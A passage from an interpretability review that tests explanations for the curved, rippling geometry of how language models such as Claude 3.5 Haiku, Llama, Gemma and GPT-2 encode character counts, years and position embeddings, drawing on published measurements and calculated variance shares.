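The order of the frequencies can also help show whether smoothness alone explains the ripples. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which examines networks trained on nuclear physics, describes phantom oscillations as usually having one frequency per component, with slower waves explaining more variance. The networks' vectors for proton numbers broke this pattern, because their leading components separated even numbers from odd ones. A smooth curve can't do that, since even and odd numbers alternate. The code with 3 and 4 cycles and no slow wave, which did well on resolution, would also break the pattern, so smoothness alone would not explain such a code if researchers found it in a language model.

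Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, point out that changing the method doesn't remove the danger. For example, jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in neural recordings, can find them where none exist. Fitting a helix to a number code could similarly find a helix that isn't there.

### From word counts to waves

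A smooth curve still needs a cause. Karkada and colleagues trace it to the training text, in a derivation that starts from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together in a window of text, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their overall frequencies. The quantity that matters is the excess over chance:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

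*M*ᵢⱼ is zero if words *i* and *j* occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than chance. Word-embedding algorithms such as word2vec look for vectors whose inner products approximately reproduce this table. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of the vectors for words *i* and *j* equals *M*ᵢⱼ.

The second step is a symmetry. The excess depends only on the interval between two months, so it is about the same for January and March as for June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they found it in Wikipedia for both months and years. Similarity in the table for months then depends only on the gap around a circle, so the table's eigenvectors are waves. The vectors have to reproduce the table, so they contain the same waves.

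The third step is to find the size of each wave, which depends on how the excess falls as the interval grows. On Wikipedia, an exponential fits this decline well for both months and years. For years, which don't wrap around, the similarity at a gap of Δ is e^(−|Δ|/σ), up to a constant that PCA removes. In the theory, the first year is at −1 and the last is at 1, and σ is the correlation length, the gap over which the similarity falls by a factor of e.

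The exponential is convenient because its eigenvectors obey the equation of a vibrating string, and the ends of the range determine which waves fit. Component *n* is a wave in *k*ₙ*x*, so it makes *k*ₙ/π cycles over the range. Its wavenumber *k*ₙ solves

- *k*ₙ = (*n* + 1)π/2 − arctan(σ*k*ₙ) for odd *n*
- *k*ₙ = *n*π/2 + arctan(*k*ₙ/(1 + σ(1 + σ)*k*ₙ²)) for even *n*

and its variance is proportional to

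*a*ₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*ₙ²)

The ripples in this derivation appear because the first few waves can't reproduce the sharp peak of an exponential. The derivation doesn't involve noise, a limit on dimensions or a later layer that reads the number.

For σ = 1, solving these equations gives 0.65, 1.05, 1.56, 2.02, 2.54 and 3.02 cycles for the first six components. On a line of 150 characters, the first component would fall slightly until about count 17, rise until about count 133, and then fall slightly again, so it is not quite monotone. A first component that rises along the whole line would point to a much longer correlation length or a different kernel (the function that gives similarity for each gap).

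### How well the predictions hold

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and estimated σ from co-occurrence counts in the same text. When they plotted one principal component against another for the years 1700 to 2020, they got Lissajous curves, the shapes a point traces when it follows one wave horizontally and another vertically. Their frequencies and relative sizes matched the prediction. The curves had small kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry between years breaks down because so many articles discuss the wars.

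The theory also matched the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, well. For US states, the theory predicted slow waves across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, Gemma, and a model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

The match in frequency alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Whatever the value of σ, the first component completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the later ones are similarly constrained. Random curves from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process would have nearly the same waves, because they have the same kind of kernel. The relative sizes of the components are a harder test. The calculated variance of the first component is nine times that of the third for a very long correlation length, 4.9 times for σ = 1 and 1.7 times for σ = 0.2. Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the text, so their predicted ratios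 could have turned out wrong.

They usually mispredict the overall size of the curve. They attribute this error to the real co-occurrence table's many negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory ignores. The error doesn't affect variance shares, which depend only on relative sizes.

Karkada and colleagues also work out how quickly a linear probe improves as it uses more components. For a variable on a circle, they prove that the unexplained variance is at most proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of components. They report that word embeddings for years follow this rate.

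On an open range, the same formulas can reach a high R² with fewer components. With σ = 1 and no noise, the calculated R² is 0.95 for the first component alone and 0.99 for the first three. Word statistics can therefore produce a code that is easy to read linearly, even without any pressure for linear readout.

### How much variance the first components can hold

The variance shares follow from the same formulas. For σ = 1, the calculated values of *a*ₙ² for the first six components are 0.391, 0.170, 0.080, 0.048, 0.031 and 0.022. The sum over all components is

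2 − 2σ + σ²(1 − e^(−2/σ))

which is 0.865 for σ = 1. The first three components therefore hold 74 percent of the variance and the first six hold 86 percent.

These are calculated shares for other correlation lengths, converted to a range of 150 counts:

| Correlation length (counts) | σ | First three components | First six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | 45% | 65% |
| 37.5 | 0.5 | 65% | 80% |
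| 75 | 1 | 74% | 86% |
| 150 | 2 | 78% | 88% |
| Much longer than the range | → ∞ | 83% | 91% |

The row for σ = 2 also applies to the idealized legislators of Diaconis and colleagues, because their table of capped distances has the same exponential form.

The last row is the same as for a random walk. When the correlation length is much longer than the range, the exponential is nearly straight over the whole range, so the squared distance between two vectors is proportional to the gap, as in a random walk. The wavenumbers become *n*π/2 and the shares 6/(π²*n*²).

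The shares in the last row are upper limits for an exponential kernel with unlimited dimensions. Haiku's 95 percent in six components and Llama's 96.8 percent in three are both higher, so this kernel can't fully explain either curve. But the excess doesn't establish a trade-off. Low-rank truncation would raise the shares by removing the fast waves, but a kernel with a rounded peak would also raise them, because its fast waves are weaker. The two can be hard to distinguish, because truncation also rounds the peak.

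### What similarity between vectors measures

The shape of the peak also determines how similarity relates to the gap between values. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume that each value has its own point on a continuous curve of unit-length vectors. They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth function of the squared gap, Δ². If so, similarity near the peak is approximately 1 − *c*Δ², where *c* is a constant, and the distance between two nearby vectors is approximately proportional to the gap.

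Adding up many small distances gives their main theorem, that the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the difference between them, however much the curve bends. The straight-line distance between 20 and 120 may be misleading, but the distance along the curve is correct. Cosine similarity contains this information because the similarities between close neighbors set the scale.

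They tested the idea on colors, dates and years. For the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small, an early language model, they linked each year's vector to its nearest neighbors and measured the distance from 1900 along these links. Ranking the years by this distance put them almost exactly in calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. This confirms that the curve keeps the years in order, but it is weaker evidence that equal intervals of time have equal lengths along the curve, since a rank correlation ignores lengths.

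An exponential kernel breaks their second assumption because its peak is a sharp point. For small gaps, the similarity is about 1 − |Δ|/σ, so the *squared* distance is proportional to the gap. With a correlation length of 75 counts and vectors of length 1, the vectors for neighboring counts are 0.16 apart, and those for counts that differ by four are 0.32 apart. That is twice as far, whereas on a smooth curve it would be four times as far. The curve's length also grows without limit as the values get more finely spaced, so the theorem doesn't apply.

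Both theories can be useful for the same model if the exponential describes wide gaps and the peak is rounded at short ones. To check this, a researcher could plot distance against gap on logarithmic axes. At short gaps, a slope of 1 would indicate a smooth curve, and a slope of ½ would indicate an exponential kernel. Noise in the averages flattens the slope, so this test needs the held-out correction described above.

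Modell and colleagues also suggest a reason for extra dimensions that doesn't depend on resolution. An arc in two dimensions is enough to read a number with one weighted sum. The curve needs *p* + 2 dimensions if the number's square, its cube and every other polynomial up to degree *p* are to be read the same way. A network whose later layers need many different functions of a number would therefore benefit from a curve with many bends, even if neighboring values were easy to tell apart. This is still a functional explanation, but it treats extra dimensions as useful for computation, whereas the trade-off explanation treats them as a drawback accepted in exchange for better resolution.

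### Where ringing separates the explanations

The data-statistics and trade-off explanations differ most sharply in the similarities between distant numbers. With an exponential kernel and unlimited dimensions, the code ripples because its principal coordinates are waves, but its similarities don't ring because e^(−|Δ|/σ) only falls as the gap Δ grows. As with the table of desired similarities, ringing appears only when the code is truncated to fewer dimensions.

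Subtracting the average vector complicates this test because it can produce what looks like the start of ringing near the ends of the range. For σ = 1 and a range of 150 counts, the calculated similarity between count 1 and the other counts falls to a low of −0.44 near count 105, then rises to −0.23 at count 150, although the original kernel never rises. But leaving the average in mixes the number with everything else that all the vectors share.

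Distances avoid this problem, because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them. An untruncated exponential kernel gives distances that only grow with the gap between counts. In the earlier five-dimensional truncated code, the distance between two vectors of length 1 reaches 1.58 at a gap of 44 and shrinks to 1.26 at a gap of 75. If the vectors differ a lot in length, the researcher should also check that those differences don't cause the shrinking.

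The presence of ringing is stronger evidence than its absence, because a code with a broad kernel can be short of dimensions without ringing visibly. For example, if an exponential kernel on a circle has a correlation length of half the circumference, and truncation keeps only the waves with one and two cycles, the calculated similarity rebounds by about 0.2 percent of its peak value, too little to notice. The rebound is this small because the slowest wave is much stronger than the ones removed.

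Ringing can also come from the data, if the kernel itself goes up and down. Gemma, for example, reads each digit as a separate token, so years with the same last digit, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors. This creates bright stripes away from the diagonal of the similarity matrix that are unrelated to the number of dimensions. Their spacing depends on the decimal system, whereas truncation predicts a spacing that depends on the range and the number of dimensions.

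A convincing test would therefore start by estimating the kernel from the training data. If the kernel falls steadily while the distances in the model grow and then shrink, data statistics don't fully explain those distances, and a limit on dimensions is the obvious candidate for what is missing. If the kernel already has the same ups and downs, the ringing doesn't support the trade-off explanation.

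### A count has no word of its own

A researcher can measure the kernel for years and months by counting words. This doesn't work for the character count, because the model computes it and no token stands for "42 characters into the line." Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads each contribute part of the curve that represents the count. Karkada and colleagues' theory must therefore be extended before it can predict anything about Haiku's character count.

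In one of their own experiments, the researchers removed the evidence about pairs of months from the Wikipedia table by setting the excess for every such pair to zero. The months still formed a circle in the correct order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary. The inner products even approximated the deleted co-occurrences. (The researchers left May out when choosing the principal axes because it is also a verb.)

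The information about the months' order came from seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December, and "beach", which occurs more often with August. Adding ten highly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which raises or lowers the probability of many words at once. The waves it produces in the full table are so strong that changing a few entries barely affects them.

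In the simple version of the theory, embeddings with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the altered table exactly, including the zeros between months, and the circle would disappear. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, including the seasonal one, so the circle remains. The data-statistics explanation can therefore include a form of truncation, and a model may have both ripples from the text and ringing from the limit on dimensions.

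The character count could be a hidden variable of the same kind, since it changes which tokens are likely. Newlines become likely near the line width, and long words become less likely just before it because they don't fit. A researcher could build the missing kernel by estimating the next-token distribution at each count and comparing these distributions. In the middle of a long line, counts 42 and 43 probably have almost the same distribution, so the kernel might be broad there and narrow near common line widths.

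Such a kernel would lack translation symmetry, as does Haiku's code, whose features respond to wider ranges later in the line. The formulas for *k*ₙ and *a*ₙ² would no longer apply, but the researcher could still compute the eigenvectors numerically, as Karkada and colleagues did for the unevenly spaced US states. The researcher could then compare the kernel's widening with that of Haiku's features. If the text made counts near common line widths easier to tell apart while Haiku's features kept getting wider, next-token statistics alone would not explain the curve.

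## Do character-count curves in language models match the predictions?

Character-count curves match the predictions loosely. Claude 3.5 Haiku and most of the open models tested store the character count along a smooth curve in three to six dimensions, and the waves in that curve have about the predicted frequencies. Almost any smooth curve has waves at those frequencies, so dimensionality is a more informative test. The results on dimensionality are mixed, and nobody has published the monotone component's share of the variance.

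### Measuring Haiku's curve

To build their dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from prose on many subjects and rewrapped it at a fixed width, always breaking lines at word boundaries. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapts to every width and usually predicts the newlines correctly by the third line.

The 150 average vectors come from the residual stream after layer 2. Six principal components account for 95 percent of their variance. The vectors trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

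The linear probe with an R² of 0.985 reads the residual stream one layer earlier. That R² implies a typical error of 4 or 5 characters, depending on how often each count occurs in the text. The probes that pick one of the 150 counts have a similar error of five characters. When Gurnee and colleagues ran PCA on the weights of those 150 probes, six components explained only 82 percent of the variance.

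Some of the missing 18 percent is probably noise from training the probes. But a classifier also gives weight to any direction that reliably separates neighboring counts, even if the curve barely extends in that direction. If faster waves in such directions help distinguish 42 from 43, the six-component summary leaves out dimensions that matter for resolution, as Olah suspected.

The truncation argument predicts that the principal components are approximately sine and cosine waves. In Haiku, Fourier waves explain at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components. Fourier waves fit a random walk about as well, even though a random walk serves no purpose. For a random walk, waves with whole numbers of cycles are calculated to explain 15 percentage points less variance than the principal components with two components, and 8 points less with six. There is no shortfall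 if the waves may also complete half cycles.

The dataset may inflate the number of dimensions. A count of 10 occurs in lines of every width, whereas a count of 140 occurs only in lines wrapped at 140 characters or more, so the average vector for 140 can also contain information about wide lines. This is plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to both count and line width. Of three features active between about 20 and 50 characters, one responds at every line width, one responds more strongly in long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line. Computing a separate curve for each width would show how many of the six dimensions represent only the count.

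### Seven open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication from February 2026, avoids this problem by using a single width. The researchers took 1,000 web documents without newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters and labeled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. They then fitted a linear probe at every layer of seven models with public weights and ran PCA at the layer where the probe did best.

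The error column in this table is calculated from R², assuming all counts up to 150 are equally common. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction contained a newline where the line should break.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Implied error (characters) | Variance in three components | Newlines predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
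| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% | 64–75% (range for Gemma-3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) |

GPT-2 is the exception in almost every column. Its larger versions are also poor at breaking lines. GPT-2 XL gets 19.7 percent of newlines right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m gets 63.8 percent. T-Tech attribute the gap to training data. This seems plausible, since counting characters would rarely have improved a model's predictions during training if the data contained little wrapped text.

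The other six models have compact curves. In Llama, three components hold 97.1 percent of the variance, and the next three add only 0.9 points. In Gemma-2-9B, a fourth component raises the total from 93.9 to 97.6 percent. An exponential kernel with unlimited dimensions allows at most 83 percent in three components and 91 percent in six, and all of these models exceed both limits.

These shares again leave two possible explanations, a limit on dimensions and a kernel with a rounded peak. The relative sizes of the first three components could help tell them apart. If a limit on dimensions truncated a sharply peaked table, the first three components would be about equally strong, with an abrupt drop after the third. If the kernel were rounded, the components would weaken gradually from the first onward.

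GPT-2 doesn't fit the exponential kernel either, although its first three components hold 78.8 percent of the variance, which is below the ceiling. An exponential kernel with that share would have about 10 points more in the next three components, but GPT-2 has only 2.9. The rest of its variance is spread thinly over many components. This pattern looks like a weak count signal plus noise in the averages.

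### Do more precise models use more dimensions?

If finer resolution requires more dimensions, models with better probes should have less of their variance in the first three components. The data fit this prediction well only if GPT-2 is excluded. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from T-Tech's figures, is −0.94 without GPT-2 and −0.21 with it, where −1 would mean that the measures rank the models in exactly opposite orders.

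This support is weak because there are only six models, and they are not independent, since two are Pythias and two are Gemmas. It is reasonable to exclude GPT-2 because it barely has a curve, but anyone who excludes it now already knows how much that changes the result. The models' order also depends on the measurement. For Llama, Todd and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.86 using counts from 20 to 150, while T-Tech obtained 0.791. Substituting the higher figure changes the correlation without GPT-2 to −0.83.

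A bigger difficulty is that a linear probe's R² doesn't measure resolution. The probe on Gemma-3-4B is typically off by about 31 characters, yet Gemma-3 models predict at least 64 percent of newlines correctly. They could hardly do that with such an inaccurate count, so later layers must decode the curve in some way that a single weighted sum can't.

Newline accuracy measures more closely what the model needs the count for, although it also depends on guessing the next word. T-Tech's figures are enough to rank five of the models (all except Llama and GPT-2) by newline accuracy. Across these five, the rank correlation between newline accuracy and the variance in three components is −0.1, practically zero.

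Haiku and Llama differ in the predicted direction. Haiku's linear probe is off by 4 or 5 characters and its curve needs six components to capture 95 percent of the variance, whereas Llama's probe is off by about 20 and its curve needs only three to pass 95 percent. But the two measurements used different mixtures of line widths and different layers, and either difference could account for some of Haiku's extra dimensions. Running both models on the same text, with a probe that picks the nearest point on the curve, would be a much better test than the existing measurements.

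### Do fewer values need fewer dimensions?

In one example from Haiku, a shorter range needs fewer dimensions. Two components capture 92 percent of the variance for the number of characters remaining in a line, when that number is below 40.

It also provides a counterexample. The embedding vectors (the inputs to the model's first layer), averaged over tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, form a circle with an oscillating third component. These three components account for only 70 percent of the variance, even though the range is much shorter. This counterexample is not decisive, because there are few long tokens and their averages may be noisy.

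In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied five other quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and counted the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance. "Numeric magnitude" here means the order of magnitude of a number in the text, so 300 and 900 have the same value.

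| Quantity | Number of values | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation level in Python code | 6 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Numeric magnitude | 9 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |
| Bracket nesting depth | 11 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |

The number of values doesn't determine the number of dimensions. Table columns and numeric magnitude both have nine values, but one takes a single component and the other takes four or five. More accurate codes also don't consistently use more dimensions. Probe accuracy for table rows is nearly the same in Gemma-2-9B (82 percent) and Qwen3-4B (80 percent), but the code takes three or four components in the Gemma models and only one in Qwen.

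Some of the low figures are misleading. In Gemma-2-2B, bracket depth 0 has a direction of its own, while depths 2 to 10 have almost identical average vectors. The single component therefore mostly separates tokens outside all brackets from tokens inside some, rather than giving a compact scale for eleven depths. The probes' accuracy reflects this, falling from at least 99 percent on training tokens to little more than half on new ones. In Qwen, the first component's share for rows and for indentation jumps to almost 100 percent in the middle layers, but one value with an unusually long average vector could cause that too.

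The high figure for numeric magnitude is similar to what a random walk would produce. A random walk through nine values has 62 percent of its variance in the first component and needs four components to reach 90 percent, while numeric magnitude has 40 to 62 percent in the first and needs four or five. The main difference from the character count is that the averages for magnitude don't follow any clear order. A theory of the best curve for a number doesn't apply if the model hasn't arranged the values along a curve.

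Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean one-dimensional codes occur when the model can compute a value from the token itself, as they think it can for brackets and table columns. That seems doubtful, since a closing bracket looks the same at every depth. Still, they are probably right to look for the cause in how the model obtains each quantity, because the trade-off explanation includes only range, noise and required resolution, and these ordinal quantities differ in many other ways.

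The character-count curves occupy few dimensions, as predicted, and fewer than an exponential kernel allows. The prediction that the number of dimensions rises with precision and range has little support so far.

### A period close to the line width

When the first two principal components of Llama's curve are plotted against each other, the curve circles the center. T-Tech measured the angle at each count, fitted a straight line to the angles and calculated how many characters a full turn would take. A full turn came to 154.7 characters for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. T-Tech notes that the figures for the three stronger models are close to the line width of 150.

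Llama's angle grows by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, so it sweeps 289 degrees over 149 steps, well short of a full turn. At that rate, a full turn would take 186 characters. The results therefore don't show that these models have tuned a wave to fit exactly once into a line of text. The fitted line is steeper than the average rate because the curve turns faster in the middle of the range than at the ends, and the middle steps have more influence on a least-squares slope.

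Smooth curves with no tuned rotation do the same. Their first component makes about half a cycle and their second about one, so the two together form a horseshoe around the center. If the waves have exactly these frequencies, and *r* is the second wave's height divided by the first's, the horseshoe sweeps

180° + 2 arctan(*r*)

For a random walk, *r* is ½ and the sweep is 233 degrees. For two waves of equal height, the sweep is 270 degrees. For a range of 150 characters, fitting a straight line to the angles of these two horseshoes, as T-Tech did, gives periods of 184 and 170 characters, respectively.

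An exponential kernel with a correlation length of 15 counts comes closer still, with a calculated sweep of 280 degrees and a period of 161 characters. That kernel can't fully explain Llama's curve, because it would put only 45 percent of the variance in three components. Llama's sweep of 289 degrees and period of 155 characters are slightly outside the range of calculated values, but the difference is too small to establish that training selected the period.

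A straight line can fit the angles well even when the direction of rotation is inconsistent. The line accounts for 89 percent of the variance in GPT-2's angles, although only 58 percent of GPT-2's steps go in the main direction of rotation, compared with 99 percent of Llama's.

Todd and colleagues have better evidence against a fixed period. They measured how well an ideal helix that turns once every 155 characters fits the activations of individual tokens in Llama. The helix accounts for 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent when counts up to 300 are included. The fit gets worse because the real curve doesn't go around a second time in the three dimensions of the helix. If Llama counted characters with a wave of period 155, the vectors for counts 151 to 300 should have started another turn.

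A good next experiment would be to wrap the text at 75 and at 300 characters, then repeat the PCA and the fit. If the fitted period stays near 155, that would suggest it is a property of the model, whereas a change to about 78 and 310 would mean that the researchers' choice of range determines it. The change seems much more likely, because T-Tech chose 150 for their test and three models from different developers are unlikely to have developed the same period independently.

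The measured ripple frequencies are therefore consistent with the trade-off explanation, but also with explanations based on data statistics or smoothness alone. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding a wave that a smooth curve shouldn't have, or showing that an expected wave is missing.

### Ringing

Ringing could provide stronger evidence, because an exponential kernel without truncation doesn't ring. Subtracting the mean can produce one apparent rebound near an end of the range, but it wouldn't easily produce the two faint bands that Haiku's probes show on each side of the main one.

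Gurnee and colleagues also compared probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3. With each layer, the central peak of the similarities narrows and the secondary peaks rise. They see this as confirming their model, in which a more sharply curved code rings more.

This detail helps distinguish between two ways of narrowing the peak. Adding dimensions to a truncated code makes the rebound slightly lower, as in the calculation for a circle. Sharpening the desired similarities while keeping the same number of dimensions makes the rebound higher, because the fastest remaining waves gain strength relative to the slow ones. Haiku's pattern resembles the second case. If that explanation is right, the number of dimensions should stay about the same from layer 0 to layer 3, while the variance becomes more evenly divided among them. Both predictions are easy to check with PCA at each layer.

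For six components with the mean subtracted, similarity should first reach zero at a gap of about 150/7, or 21 characters. Gurnee and colleagues plot the similarities at counts 30, 60, 90 and 120 but don't give a number for this gap.

A similar pattern occurs in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how the model tracks the distance to a target length, for example when a user asks for a sentence of exactly ten words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end approaches.

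An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token. The researchers tested three heads on prompts containing three random strings of the same length, between 5 and 49 characters. The keys at the end of the second string represent its length, and the queries inside the third string represent the current position. Both sets of vectors lie on curves. For two of the three heads, the vectors are most similar when position and length are approximately equal. As the difference between position and length grows, the similarity drops, then rises slightly near the largest differences.

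Dunefsky and colleagues interpret this as the same ringing as in Haiku. It may be, but they first subtracted the mean keys and queries, which can produce a rebound in the corners without any truncation. Because they compared keys with queries, the attention head's own weights could also contribute. Measuring distances between the keys for different lengths would avoid both problems. Neither T-Tech nor Todd and colleagues report similarities between counts, so Haiku remains the only model with good evidence of ringing in a character-count curve.

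### How large is the monotone component?

No one has reported this as a share of variance for Haiku or any of T-Tech's models. The high R² of Haiku's linear probe is not enough to determine that share.

For Llama, we can at least put an upper limit on the share of variance that the steadily rising component accounts for. It is the third component in the curve that Todd and colleagues measured. PCA orders components by variance, and the first three together account for 96.8 percent, so the third can account for at most a third of that, or about 32 percent.

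Truncation and the exponential kernel both predict that the slowest wave comes first, but the steadily rising component comes third. This discrepancy is minor for truncation, because a sharp table gives all the remaining waves nearly equal strength and a small disturbance could change their order. It is more serious for an exponential kernel with a long correlation length, because at 75 counts or more the kernel gives the slowest wave at least 45 percent of the variance.

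It also suggests that the need for linear readout has little effect on the shape of Llama's curve. Truncating to three equally strong components would by itself give the monotone component a third of the variance. If a network had to make the count especially easy to read with one weighted sum, its monotone component should be larger than that, and Llama's is not.

This conclusion depends on how cleanly PCA isolates the trend. Principal components are uncorrelated, but a sine wave that makes one full cycle overlaps considerably with a straight line. PCA therefore puts some of any trend into the rotating pair, so the third component may understate the trend. A measure that doesn't depend on PCA's axes would consider every direction in the three-dimensional space along which the averages only rise or only fall as the character count increases, and choose the one where they vary most. The share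 of variance along that direction would give the size of the monotone component.

Bassi and Tomar come closest to such a measurement for other quantities. They report the first component's share of the variance and, separately, a score for how well the order of the values along that component matches their true order. Together, these numbers would nearly show how much of the code rises steadily if they described the same vectors, but the order score applies to the vectors after an attention head has transformed them into queries. For Qwen3-4B's indentation levels, the score is at least 0.77 in the heads that rearrange the curve most, so those queries roughly preserve the order. The score doesn't measure how large the ordered part is in the residual stream. The variance share doesn't measure this reliably either, since the bracket example shows that a first component with over 90 percent of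 the variance can be little more than the difference between zero and everything else.

### Features that get wider along the line

The clearest mismatch is that in Haiku, nearby counts get harder to tell apart further along the line, whereas the simplest versions of the trade-off explanation assume equal resolution throughout. The truncated similarity table and the simulation on a sphere both treat every count alike, so 120 should be as easy to tell from 121 as 20 is from 21.

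The evidence is that the *tuning curves* of Haiku's ten count features, which show each feature's average activity at each count, widen as the count increases. Gurnee and colleagues found these features with dictionary learning, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They compare the widening to number perception in humans and animals, where larger numbers are also harder to tell apart.

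Tuning curves may reflect the dictionary as well as the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that dictionaries of this kind often divide some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and cover others with several redundant features. The dictionary is probably not the main reason Haiku's tuning curves widen at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar curves with dictionaries of three different sizes, and the probes, which don't use a dictionary, show the same widening. In the open models, the most position-sensitive features peak at counts across almost the whole line, but T-Tech don't report whether features that peak later have wider tuning curves.

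The cube-root rule from Campello and colleagues could explain the widening, because only long lines reach high counts, which makes those counts rare. If the training text had the same mixture of line widths as the Haiku dataset, with equal amounts of text at each width, count 45 would be about five times as common as count 120. Two of Haiku's features respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, so each is about 20 characters wide. For a feature 20 characters wide at count 45, the cube-root rule predicts a counterpart about 34 characters wide at count 120.

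A simpler possible explanation involves no trade-off. Haiku's early attention heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the newline and an average token length, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If each token adds a small random error, the total error grows with the square root of the count. If feature widths grew the same way, the feature at 120 would be about 33 characters wide, which is nearly what the trade-off predicts. If widths grew in direct proportion to the count, as they roughly do in human number perception, that feature would be 53 characters wide.

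Accumulated error would widen the tuning curves even if the curve in activation space encoded every count in the same way. A tuning curve averages over all tokens with the same true count, so it widens when the model's estimates for those tokens vary more. Researchers could remove this effect by grouping tokens by the model's estimate, which is the nearest point on the curve in activation space, instead of by the true count. Any remaining widening would come from the code itself.

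Researchers could compare texts with short and long tokens at the same character count. Text with short tokens takes more tokens to reach that count, so accumulated error should make the features wider there. If resolution depends only on how common each count was in training, token length should make no difference.

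## Do learned position embeddings match the predictions?

Learned position embeddings match the predictions best in GPT-2, whose position vectors have nearly constant length and form a compact helix. The match is much worse across models. Some models with plenty of room for position vectors have ripples and some with little room don't, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the only cause.

### One trained vector per position

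Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs another source of position information. Many older models, including GPT-2, BERT and OPT, have a table with one vector for each position. For example, they add the vector for position 137 to the vector of whichever token is there. Training adjusts every entry in the table. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that the design doesn't tie a position's vector to those of its neighbors. If the vectors form a smooth curve, training must have produced it.

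The table of learned position embeddings is a cleaner test than the character count because researchers can read the vectors directly from the model's weights, without choosing texts, averaging over tokens or accounting for line widths.

GPT-2's last position is a built-in control for whether the curve comes from training. The model has 1,024 positions, numbered from 0, and during training there was no next token to predict at position 1023. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect that this position is undertrained because its vector has unusually low variance. The vector also lies off the curve that the others form. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same outlier in a much smaller network, where the last vector is close to the origin. If the curve came from the vectors'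 starting values, the last vector should lie on it too.

This is evidence about older models. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary embeddings, which apply fixed rotations to the vectors that attention compares instead of adding a learned vector (Luo and Love, 2025, *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*). Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each position and still found a smooth, low-dimensional curve in Llama 2. The curve was much smaller relative to the activations as a whole than in GPT-2 (a ratio of 0.14, compared with 0.84).

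### The helix in GPT-2

The 2023 blog post mentioned earlier found that three principal components capture about 90 percent of the variance of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional position vectors, and that the vectors form a helix when plotted along those components. The post left out position 0 because its vector is always an outlier. The two-layer network also has a helix. It has only attention layers, so the explanation for the helix can't depend on MLP layers.

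Like most of the character-count curves, this share is above the 83 percent ceiling for an exponential kernel, so either a limit on dimensions or a rounded peak could explain it. Not all of the remaining variance is noise, since capturing the table very well takes about 30 directions. The token vectors spread over many more directions and mostly avoid the ones that the position vectors use. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the highest cosine similarity between a token vector and a position vector is 0.15. We would expect this separation if the two kinds of information compete for dimensions.

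The number of turns could be more informative than the dimensionality. The first three components of an ordinary smooth curve make about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles, so the curve winds around its axis little more than once. A helix with three or four turns in its leading components would be missing the slower waves from those components. Neither smoothness nor truncation would explain that, but a need for resolution might.

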